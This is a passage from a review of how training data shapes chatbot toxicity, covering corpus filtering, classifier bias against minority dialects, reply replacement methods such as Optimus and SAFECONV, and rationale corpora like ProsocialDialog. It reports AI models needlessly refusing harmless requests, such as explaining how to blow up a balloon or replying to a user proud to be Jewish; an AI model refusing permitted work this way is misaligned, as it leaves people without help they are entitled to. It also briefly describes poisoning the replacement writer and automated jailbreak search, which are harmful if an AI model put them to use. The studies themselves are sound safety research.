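Removing less than a tenth of the documents in the Pile cut toxic generation by 18.1% and only slightly weakened toxicity detection. The classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 discarded 19% of the corpus, while the word list had to discard 29% for about the same reduction in toxic generation.

The 18.1% figure averages three tests with very different results. On prompts about gender, race and religion, the toxicity score fell by more than a third, from 4.6 to 2.9. On prompts that were already toxic, it fell only from 88.9 to 83.3. As with BlenderBot, cleaner data helped much less when the model responded to toxic text.

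Filtering C4 also made models slightly worse at answering questions. A cut-off of 0.5 lowered their average score by 2.0%. The filtered corpus was smaller, which may explain part of the loss, but removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raised the score by 1.7%. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a percentage point or two could be due to chance.

Filtering training data for quality can make a model's output more toxic. In one study, removing the 9% of C4 that a classifier rated lowest for quality increased toxic generation by 7.3%. Removing the documents rated highest also increased it, by 9.7%, so the quality score alone doesn't explain the effect.

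Longpre and colleagues recommend preserving a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pre-training, then discouraging toxic output with later methods. That advice suits a general-purpose model better than a small chatbot with no further safety training.

### Dialects and minorities

Toxicity classifiers flag African-American English too often, partly because labellers who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in comments labelled toxic, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity. A filter based on such a classifier removes harmless conversations by and about these groups.

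In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered at three Perspective cut-offs. The strictest (0.05) left 22% of the documents. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. With the strictest filter, this share was 17% for harmless prompts and 41% for toxic ones, compared with 44% and 87% with no added filter. Human raters also judged the filtered models less toxic.

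The strictest filter also made the model about as poor at predicting web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and it affected text about or by some groups more than others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards it did worse on both, especially on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the model had been best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and its predictions of that text worsened the most. The model also lost more of its ability to predict tweets in African-American English than tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. It had already been worse at African-American English, probably because that dialect makes up only about 0.07% of C4's documents.

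The classifier's bias can also distort measurements of how well filtering works. Human raters in a study by Welbl and colleagues judged most of the high-scoring text from the most heavily filtered models to be harmless. For the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Trying to lower that model's score further might only teach it not to mention gay people.

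Checking the output worked better here too. The model with no added filter could write up to four continuations, stopping at the first one a separate classifier accepted. This reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text to 5%, and the developer did not have to discard any training data. But the classifier can have its own biases.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2, although they did not filter its pre-training corpus. They fine-tuned the model on comments labelled non-toxic and tried three ways of steering or selecting its output. To separate dialect from content, they compared harmless tweets in African-American English with equivalents in White-aligned English. Both fine-tuning and steering increased perplexity disproportionately on the African-American English versions.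 With one steering method, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Crowdworkers found that text from all the detoxified models tended to wander off topic when the prompt was in African-American English. A chatbot user who writes in this dialect might therefore get less relevant answers unless they change how they write. The researchers also cite Zo, a chatbot Microsoft released after Tay, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

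Welbl and colleagues do not think this trade-off is inevitable, since a less biased classifier would remove harmless text less often. But a developer who checks only the average toxicity score would not notice the problem.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make the most direct argument against filtering. They accept that toxic data makes a newly pre-trained model more toxic, but argue that it also makes the toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

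Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts. Inside a network, a text becomes a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

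$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. Suppose a developer shifts the model 10 units away from toxicity. If the entanglement is 0.8, the shift also moves the model 8 units along an unrelated concept, which could damage its writing. If the entanglement is 0.2, the unwanted movement is only 2 units.

Li and colleagues first trained a tiny network to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, the directions representing them overlapped heavily with others. Adding examples of the rare patterns reduced their overlap to about the same level as the rest. Heavy filtering might likewise leave a model with a representation of toxicity that overlaps with those of other concepts.

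They then pre-trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion parameters. They used the same amount of text from C4 for every version and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan data about one percentage point more accurately, on average, than from that of the model trained with none. The result fits the theory, although accuracy is only indirect evidence of less entanglement.

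The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The scores are Perspective ratings, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction as it generates text.

| Later remedy | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
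|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without a remedy, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the remedies it was less toxic. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan data peaked at around 10% and then shrank. Li and colleagues also used an automated attack that searches for prompts that produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often against both models, but strong steering reduced its success rate to 38.5% for the 10% model and 46% for the clean one.

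Strong steering reduced toxicity the most, but it also raised the 10% model's perplexity on ordinary web text from about 14 to 25, so its writing probably suffered. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With medium steering, the 10% model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. The 10% model scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so the advantage of toxic data at this level of loss depended on the test.

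The models in the experiment were also very different from current assistants. They were small and learned from at most 25.7 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion. Steering produced the most striking results, while ordinary fine-tuning, which is much more common, gained only two or three points. Li and colleagues did not test conversations, so they could not tell whether the models became more or less likely to agree with an offensive user. They added 4chan data to a clean corpus, so they also did not test what happens when a developer leaves in the milder toxicity of ordinary web pages.

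### Filtering at different stages

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives the argument some support. It found that removing text related to biological threats from pre-training data protected the model even when someone later tampered with it. Filtering out toxic text has not worked as well. Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues both found that, after safety training, models with filtered pre-training data were sometimes more vulnerable to certain attacks than models with unfiltered data. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model can also assemble an insult from everyday words more easily than it can reconstruct a missing scientific fact.

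Filtering toxic examples still makes sense for the data used in later training, where the model learns directly how to respond. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared models trained further on harmless data with models whose data also included a small proportion of unsafe examples. On one set of test prompts, the unsafe examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 4.7% to 9.3% for Pythia-1B, and from 32.0% to 40.7% for the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

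Filtering at this stage still depends on the classifier, and an inaccurate one can leave toxicity behind, remove useful conversations, or both (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, *Optimus*, 2025). Studies from late 2026 by Balcells Obeso and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues found that training data can still do harm after passing a safety screen or being diluted with clean data.

Developers can combine filtering with later safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual and other "not safe for work" material from the pre-training corpus. They then trained a separate copy of the model on safety principles and used it as one of two teachers for the final version.

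## Replacing bad replies with better ones

Filtering leaves a model with few examples of good replies to abuse, so it must rely on what it learned from other conversations. Replacement keeps the offensive message but pairs it with a better reply, and ordinary training then makes that reply more likely after similar messages. Xu and colleagues used this method to train BlenderBot to change the subject.

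The cheapest way to replace bad replies is to use the same stock sentence for all of them. Paid writers or a language model can also compose a new reply for each conversation, or the developer can search the corpus for an existing safe reply that seems to fit.

In *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024) searched for safe replies to replace the unsafe ones in a corpus of about 11,000 exchanges. They matched messages to safe replies either by shared words or by embeddings. Three raters each judged 50 exchanges from each version, and found 14 to 16 unsafe replies in the original sample and 5 to 7 in the revised ones. But matching by words often produced irrelevant replies. A parent of four who described a partner's abuse got a reply about "a full face mask", apparently because both texts contained the word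 "full". The raters found 35 to 39 relevant replies in that version, compared with 43 to 47 in the version matched by embeddings.

The chatbots trained on these replies had similar faults. When a user wrote about wanting to die, the chatbot trained on word-matched replies said it didn't know what the user meant. That reply is generic and doesn't help someone in danger, even though it contains no insult.

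### How Optimus works

Optimus, a method by Cheruvu and colleagues, combines replacement with preference training. It is for developers who fine-tune a model on conversations that may contain toxic replies, whether accidental or planted.

To find the toxic replies, the researchers first show each exchange to LLaMA-2-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and ask whether it would be safe to write the next turn. They flag the exchange if the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5 relative to "yes". This method found 86% of offensive replies, compared with 52% for Perspective and 55% for OpenAI's Moderation service. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless exchanges were crowdworkers' chats about assigned personas, while the toxic ones came from other sources, including Reddit and attempts to provoke chatbots.

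The second step is to replace every flagged reply. One version of Optimus replaces them all with "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", followed by thanks for talking. In the other, LLaMA-2-Chat writes an empathetic reply to each message. For example, if a user asks about legalising hate crimes, the chatbot might decline and suggest focusing on "inclusivity and respect".

The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired corpus. This may not be enough, because fine-tuning gives every example equal weight and the toxic replies that the classifier missed are still there. The last step is therefore preference training, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For a message $x$, a replacement $h$ and the original toxic reply $t$, it maximises the average of

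$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of this step. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a reply has become since then. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Smaller values of $\beta$ let the chatbot move further from the frozen copy.

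When training starts, both fractions equal 1, so $\sigma$ gives 0.5. Cheruvu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3. If training doubles the probability of the replacement and halves that of the toxic reply, $\sigma$ gives 0.60. A tenfold rise and a tenfold fall would give 0.80. The researchers expect the effect to carry over to toxic replies that the classifier missed.

### Toxicity after filtering and replacement

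Cheruvu and colleagues tested Optimus by adding toxic exchanges to a harmless corpus. In one test, 30% of the examples had offensive replies, such as insults and threats. In the other, 10% had replies that are harmful mainly in context, because they agree with a toxic message, express prejudice or ignore signs that the user is at risk. The researchers then sent each chatbot 1,000 toxic messages and counted the toxic replies with a separate classifier.

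The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat model. The column headings give the kind of toxic reply in the training data and the tool that flagged it.

| Training | Offensive, LLaMA-2 | Offensive, Moderation | In context, LLaMA-2 | In context, Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 8.8% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Toxic corpus, no remedy | 50.8% | 50.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
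| Filtering only | 28.2% | 38.0% | 44.1% | 53.0% |
| Stock replies | 0.9% | 7.3% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Contextual replies | 7.1% | 27.5% | 7.6% | 19.5% |
| Stock replies, then preferences | 0.2% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Contextual replies, then preferences | 1.2% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 9.7% |

After filtering, the toxicity rate was still more than three times as high as after training on a clean corpus. Replacing the same flagged replies worked far better, which supports the idea that a model needs good answers to imitate. For two smaller chatbots, BART and a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, replacement alone brought toxicity below the clean-corpus level, whichever kind of replacement reply was used.

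Stock replies reduced toxicity more than contextual ones in every column. One likely reason is that a sentence repeated thousands of times is easy to learn, so the chatbot also gives it after toxic messages whose replies the classifier missed. Preference training narrowed the gap but didn't work well by itself. Without replacements in the fine-tuning data, 30.9% of replies were toxic in the in-context test, compared with 3.2% for the full method.

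All these rates are probably too low. The researchers counted toxic replies with a classifier they had tuned to avoid false alarms, and it found only about 60% of the toxic replies in its own test data.

### When the classifier misses most toxic replies

Commercial classifiers were especially poor at spotting replies that ignored a user's distress. The Moderation service found 37% of them and Perspective found 20%. When Cheruvu and colleagues used the Moderation service with contextual replies, the chatbot gave a toxic reply to 34.3% of messages expressing distress. Preference training lowered that to 20.4%.

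In a harder test, the researchers made their own classifier miss 85% of one kind of in-context harm, leaving its detection of the other two kinds unchanged. With contextual replies and preference training, the overall toxicity rate was 9.8% when the classifier missed replies that ignored risk and 13.6% when it missed prejudiced opinions, near or below the 13.1% for a clean corpus. The rate was 46.0% when it missed replies that agreed with toxic messages, and still 28.3% when it missed 55% of those replies instead of 85%.

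Agreement was the largest of the three groups, so missing it left more toxic examples in the corpus than missing either of the others. Optimus can therefore tolerate a classifier that misses one kind of toxic reply if that kind is a small part of the problem. Agreement with offensive remarks is also common on Reddit and hard for classifiers to detect, so a developer using forum data could easily miss a large share of the toxic replies.

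### Effects on ordinary conversation

Cheruvu and colleagues also measured the quality of replies to 1,000 harmless messages, using perplexity, Fréchet BERT distance and GRADE. Fréchet BERT distance compares the embeddings of the chatbot's replies with those of human replies. Lower is better for both perplexity and Fréchet BERT distance. GRADE scores how well a reply fits the message, from 0 to 1. The next table gives the results for the LLaMA-2 chatbot in the offensive-reply test, with LLaMA-2-Chat as the classifier.

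| Training | Perplexity | Distance from human replies | Fit with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 4.27 | 0.102 | 0.606 |
| Toxic corpus, no remedy | 5.31 | 0.098 | 0.606 |
| Stock replies | 5.21 | 0.100 | 0.601 |
| Contextual replies | 4.82 | 0.097 | 0.604 |
| Stock replies, then preferences | 5.96 | 0.105 | 0.598 |
| Contextual replies, then preferences | 6.22 | 0.104 | 0.624 |

Filtering alone had little effect on quality. The full method raised perplexity by about 40% or more compared with the clean corpus, but barely changed the other two measures.

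The BlenderBot results are clearer evidence that a stock reply can affect harmless conversations. In the in-context test, replacing toxic replies with the stock sentence lowered BlenderBot's fit score from 0.608 to 0.572, while replacing them with contextual replies lowered it to 0.604. The distance from human replies rose from 0.965 to 1.161 with the stock sentence and to 1.019 with contextual replies.

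### Why a stock reply is generic

A stock reply is generic by design because it has to suit any toxic message. In the offensive-reply test, the classifier found about 86% of 12,000 toxic replies, so about 10,300 of the 40,000 training examples ended with the same apology. If all the messages were different, that reply would have an entropy of about 13.3 bits, nearly twice that of "yes" in DailyDialog. Csaky and colleagues' filter for dull replies would remove the apology straight away, so the two remedies would work against each other.

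The chatbot can limit the damage by learning to apologise only after toxic messages, but an apology that ignores a user's distress is still a poor answer. Cheruvu and colleagues measured quality only on harmless messages, so their scores don't measure how bland the chatbots' replies became when users were abusive or at risk.

Replies written for the context should suffer less from this problem. After fine-tuning, they fit harmless messages at least as well as stock replies did in 17 of 18 comparisons. But contextual replies can also be formulaic. For example, a refusal to discuss hate followed by an appeal for respect would suit thousands of hateful messages.

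### Replies written by people

People can often correct an unsafe reply without discarding its point. For *SAFECONV*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) had annotators review 160,000 Chinese exchanges from the social network Weibo. For each unsafe reply, the annotators marked the words that made it unsafe and wrote an alternative. The researchers told them to avoid replies that might end the conversation, such as "Ok".

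In one example, a user says that Bill ate their donut and that they are going to punch him. The original reply calls the user a fool and says the matter is too trivial for a fight. The safe alternative calls the user too impulsive but still advises against fighting, whereas a canned reply would suggest talking about cats.

The marked words account for most of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues hid them from a safety classifier, it rated 96.7% of the replies it had previously flagged as unsafe to be safe. A replacement can therefore often keep much of the original reply. Replies that offend only in context are harder to repair, because the unsafe part is usually a whole clause or sentence.

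The researchers used the annotators' corrections to train a rewriter, a separate model that turns an unsafe reply into a safe one. They attached it to four Chinese chatbots with up to 970 million parameters. The classifier then flagged 60% to 68% fewer replies, and further training with its scores as a reward increased the reduction to between 80% and 86%. A rewriter that couldn't see the user's message left 21% to 59% more unsafe replies than one that could.

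Five people also rated samples of the replies, scoring quality from 1 to 5.

| Replies | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 | 2.27 | 2.85 | 92.6% |
| Rewritten | 3.25 | 2.29 | 2.75 | 36.5% |
| Rewritten after further training | 3.38 | 2.39 | 2.79 | 9.7% |

The replies became much safer. They lost only a little information, mostly because the rewriter sometimes deleted unsafe content without replacing it. The quality scores cover only replies that the rewriter made safe, so they leave out its failures. It sometimes copied the unsafe reply, and once it turned "He is such a stupid person" into "He is such a person". The original chatbots were also not very coherent, so their replies had less quality to lose than a current assistant's would. Because Zhang and colleagues corrected the chatbots' output, their results show that good replacements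 exist, but not how well a chatbot would learn from them.

Human writers can be evasive too. When a user asked whether China's COVID-19 controls were excessive, annotators marked the reply "Why not?" as unsafe. The human-written alternative was "I don't have any opinion, let's talk about something else." This reply would suit almost any political question, and a model trained on many like it would learn to avoid politics.

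### A corpus written by a model

SODA takes replacement further by having GPT-3.5 write whole conversations, which Kim and colleagues estimate cost about two cents each. They removed 4.3% of the conversations because a safety model classified them as needing someone to intervene, usually in a crime or an emergency, and about 1% more for violence, hate or sexual content. The filtering makes the corpus safer but also removes situations in which a good reply matters most.

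The researchers trained a chatbot called COSMO on SODA and ProsocialDialog, a corpus of constructive replies to harmful messages. Human judges then compared COSMO's replies with others.

| Comparison | Conversations from | COSMO preferred overall | COSMO more specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMO-3B and BlenderBot-3B | DailyDialog | 72% | 61% |
| COSMO-3B and human replies | DailyDialog | 55% | 54% |
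| COSMO-11B and GPT-3.5 | SODA | 53% | 69% |
| COSMO-11B and ChatGPT | SODA | 50% | 30% |

COSMO was not trained on DailyDialog, so its results there suggest that a filtered, machine-written corpus can produce a more specific chatbot than Reddit and crowdworkers' conversations can. COSMO's replies and the human replies did not differ in specificity by a statistically significant amount. ChatGPT was more specific than COSMO, but judges found COSMO's replies more natural in 61% of comparisons. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because ChatGPT's developers trained it to be informative and helpful.

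These comparisons show that training on a safety-filtered corpus doesn't have to make a chatbot's replies dull. They didn't measure toxicity, so they don't show how COSMO responds to abuse.

### Needless refusal

In current assistants, the tradeoff between safety and blandness often appears as needless refusal, a kind of evasive reply in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to training that pairs harmful requests with refusals, which teaches the model to associate refusing with everything common in those requests, including harmless words.

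In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how the wording of refusals affects this. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful ones. Some replies contained a stock refusal, some gave a reason, and some did both. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with harmless requests that look risky (from XSTest and OKTest) and with harmful ones (from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

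| Replies to harmful requests | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Varied refusals and reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

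The model trained on both stock refusals and reasons declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained only on reasons gave instructions, but still warned against blowing up a house.

Opening every reply with "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much harm as a stock refusal, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. A fixed opening seems to teach the model to recognise a type of request by its surface features and give a scripted reply. Using 15 different refusals reduced the harm, but leaving refusals out reduced it more.

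In another test, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only when a harmful request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance with harmless requests containing "money" fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal was paired with that word, and to 42% when it was paired with any of the other four words. The effect can therefore spread to words other than the one paired with the refusal.

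Contextual reasons did not completely remove the trade-off between answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. In Mistral 7B, replacing stock refusals and reasons with reasons that named the request raised compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 49% to 83%. Compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. On four tests with adversarial wording, stock refusals alone, the least informative replies, gave Llama the weakest protection. It complied with 25% of harmful requests after training on them, compared with 21% after stock refusals with reasons and 20% after reasons alone.

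### Refusal in current assistants

Some models refuse harmless requests much more often than others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones.

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Unsafe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
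| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a model can be safe without many needless refusals. But these models differ in many ways, and making any one of them more cautious could still lead it to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

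As with toxicity filters, the mistakes can affect minorities. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B replied that it could not provide a response that people might see as discriminatory.

Developers have started to train models to give useful partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI previously taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse, which works poorly when a question has both harmless and dangerous uses. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, perhaps for a celebration or to build explosives. The newer training judges the safety of the answer rather than the user's intentions, and favours the most helpful answer within the safety rules. OpenAI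 reports that this made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than its refusal-trained predecessor o3, and that controlled experiments showed the same pattern.

Results for 2026 models are mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model while remaining safe on most harmful requests. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refuses harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

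Better training replies can't prevent needless blocks by filters that are separate from the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes such filters for cybersecurity and biology, which appear quite sensitive.

### Habits of the author model

One objection to machine-written replacements is that they spread the habits of the model that wrote them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-3.5 probably affected the kinds of conversation in SODA. The conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote without a story to work from also support this objection. Judges found them less specific and less interesting than SODA's, and their vocabulary was less varied.

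Results from Optimus fit the objection too. BlenderBot and BART predicted human conversation worse with contextual replies, which LLaMA-2-Chat wrote, than with stock ones. In the in-context test, BART's perplexity was 22.5 with contextual replies and 19.7 with stock ones. The LLaMA-2 chatbot, before preference training, had lower perplexity with contextual replies. One would expect this pattern if the contextual replies carried a LLaMA style that was new to the other two chatbots, although Cheruvu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

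A chatbot could also become too cautious if the model that writes its training replies is too cautious. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama models refused more harmless prompts than Qwen models across several generations. Optimus uses LLaMA-2-Chat both to decide which replies are toxic and to write the contextual replacements, so any excess caution could affect both steps. Cheruvu and colleagues did not measure needless refusals, but they found that an attacker able to add text to the training messages could make LLaMA-2-Chat write toxic replacements in 10.5% of attempts. With these toxic replacements in the data, Optimus reduced the toxicity rate from 50.1% to 17.3%, still above the clean-corpus level.

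Developers can counter some of these habits with varied prompts and filters. COSMO was trained on conversations generated by GPT-3.5, yet judges found its replies more specific than GPT-3.5's in 69% of comparisons. COSMO had an advantage because both chatbots were replying to conversations from SODA, but it had not simply learned to copy GPT-3.5's bland replies.

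## Adding explanations to the data

A better reply shows a model what to say in one kind of conversation, but not why. Some developers therefore add a rationale, a written reason for a reply or a label. They expect a model that has learned the reasons to better handle messages unlike those in its training data.

### Four kinds of rationale

Researchers use the word for four kinds of text, and only two of them can directly change what a reply model learns.

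| Kind of rationale | Example | Does the reply model learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| A note that helps people check the data | A short justification beside a web page's safety rating | No |
| A reason for a safety label | "Speaker doesn't have a good reason for borrowing the car and disappearing" | Not directly |
| A rule or line of reasoning that the model writes with its reply | "You should look out for others", followed by a reply based on that rule | Yes |
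| A text that teaches principles apart from any reply | An article on why harassment hurts people | Yes |

Explanations can improve a corpus even when the chatbot isn't trained to write them. Maini and colleagues report that asking a GPT-4 model to justify its safety ratings improved the ratings. Reasons for labels can also help developers train a more accurate classifier, which changes which examples stay in the corpus.

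### Building ProsocialDialog

ProsocialDialog, one of the two corpora used to train the chatbot COSMO, pairs harmful messages with constructive replies and the rules those replies are based on. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, objected to canned replies that change the subject, because such replies interrupt the conversation and can shut down harmless talk about race or gender. They wanted a chatbot to answer a harmful message by appealing to a social norm.

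The corpus has 58,137 dialogues, 331,362 utterances and 160,295 different rules of thumb, which are one-sentence norms such as "You should look out for others". The researchers took harmful situations from three existing collections. About 62% came from a set of everyday situations with social norms attached, 21% from a set of prejudiced posts, and 17% from a set of short scenarios in which someone does something clearly wrong.

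GPT-3 played the problematic speaker, because writing such messages could have harmed human workers psychologically. It turned each situation into an opening remark, drafted a follow-up question, and answered that question in character. A crowdworker then based a reply on one or two rules of thumb. Workers wrote about 60% of these rules themselves and picked the rest from suggestions. GPT-3 continued the conversation, the worker replied again, and so on for up to six turns.

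The researchers asked workers to show empathy and to suggest a better course of action as well as criticising. Three other workers then checked each dialogue for incoherent or harsh replies, and the researchers had 13.9% of the dialogues redone after the first check.

In one dialogue, a speaker wants to pull a fire alarm as a prank to cause a panic. The worker's rule is that this is wrong when there is no fire, and a later reply explains that the prank is a crime and wastes the fire department's resources. Other rules are more debatable. When a speaker says that relatives cut her out of their lives after an abortion, the worker applies the rule that families should work things out, and tells her that family should always be there for one another. Almost all the workers were from the United States, and of those who answered a survey, 73% were white and 62% leaned liberal. A chatbot that learns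 these rules therefore learns the norms of this group of workers.

The corpus also contains 497,043 safety labels, each with a one-sentence explanation. Annotators judged whether GPT-3's side of the conversation was casual, needed a careful reply, or needed a person to intervene. The researchers did not train their chatbot to produce these explanations.

### Rule and reply against reply alone

To test whether the rules help, Kim and colleagues trained two versions of a chatbot called Prost. Both started from the 2.7-billion-parameter Reddit model that BlenderBot was built on, and both learned from ProsocialDialog mixed with six ordinary dialogue corpora. One version learned only the reply $u$ to a context $c$, so training raised $p(u \mid c)$. The other learned to write the rule $r$ first and then the reply:

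$$p(u,r \mid c) = p(r \mid c)\,p(u \mid r,c)$$

The model predicts its reply from text that includes the rule it has just written, so the rule helps only if it is a good one. Suppose a model objects to a harmful message 60% of the time after writing a relevant rule and 20% of the time after writing an irrelevant one. If 80% of its rules are relevant, it will object 52% of the time overall. If only 30% are relevant, it will object 32% of the time, and a model that skips the rule and objects 40% of the time would do better.

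Judges compared the two versions' replies to 400 test conversations from ProsocialDialog.

| Quality judged | Reply-only version better | Tie | Rule-and-reply version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages good behaviour | 12.9% | 69.8% | 17.1% |
| Engaged with the speaker | 12.7% | 70.7% | 16.4% |
| Respectful | 10.9% | 79.3% | 9.7% |
| Coherent | 12.7% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Best overall | 21.9% | 48.3% | 29.6% |

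Most comparisons were ties. The rule-and-reply version was ahead by about eight percentage points overall, but its lead on encouraging good behaviour, the quality the rules were meant to improve, was only about four points and could be due to chance.

The choice of starting model mattered more. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on the same mixture of corpora, judges preferred the rule-and-reply version of Prost by 40.2% to 19.8%. Prost also beat GPT-3 by 75.2% to 10.7%, but GPT-3 had not been trained on this kind of conversation.

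The rules also raised automatic scores slightly. The reply-only version scored 30.3 on word overlap with the human replies, and the rule-and-reply version scored 31.1. When the researchers supplied the rule the human worker had used, the score rose to 32.8, so better rules would probably have helped a little more. The two versions scored almost the same on DailyDialog and the other ordinary corpora.

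None of these tests measured how generic the replies were. The question about engagement comes closest, but it was about whether a reply was engaged, inquisitive or empathetic, and a generic reply like "I'm sorry to hear that" could pass. Rules of thumb are also general by design, so a reply that only restates one might suit many conversations.

### Replies to real toxic comments

GPT-3 wrote most of the harmful messages in ProsocialDialog, so Kim and colleagues also tested Prost on Reddit comments from ToxiChat, which was not in its training data. They scored the replies with classifiers, following the method of Baheti and colleagues. The table includes BlenderBot 2, which can search the internet, and Instruct GPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions.

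| Model | Disagrees | Agrees | Offensive | Contains a listed toxic phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| Prost, rule and reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% | 13.3% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% | 5.3% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

Learning the rules had a much larger effect here than in the human ratings. Prost's replies disagreed with toxic comments more than twice as often and agreed with them less often, but the classifier also marked three times as many of its replies as offensive.

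Kim and colleagues think many of the flagged replies were false alarms. A reply such as "It's not right to think gays are animals" repeats the insult to reject it, and classifiers often handle negation badly. Negation words appeared in 88% of the rule-and-reply version's output and 72% of the other version's, which fits this explanation. But nobody read the flagged replies to check how many were offensive, so the effect of the rules on toxicity remains uncertain.

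A developer who chose between the two versions by toxicity score alone would reject the one that objects more often. BlenderBot 2 and Instruct GPT-3 look safer on some of these measures partly because at least 90% of their replies were neutral. A neutral reply to a hateful remark can seem to condone it.

### Supplying rules to other models

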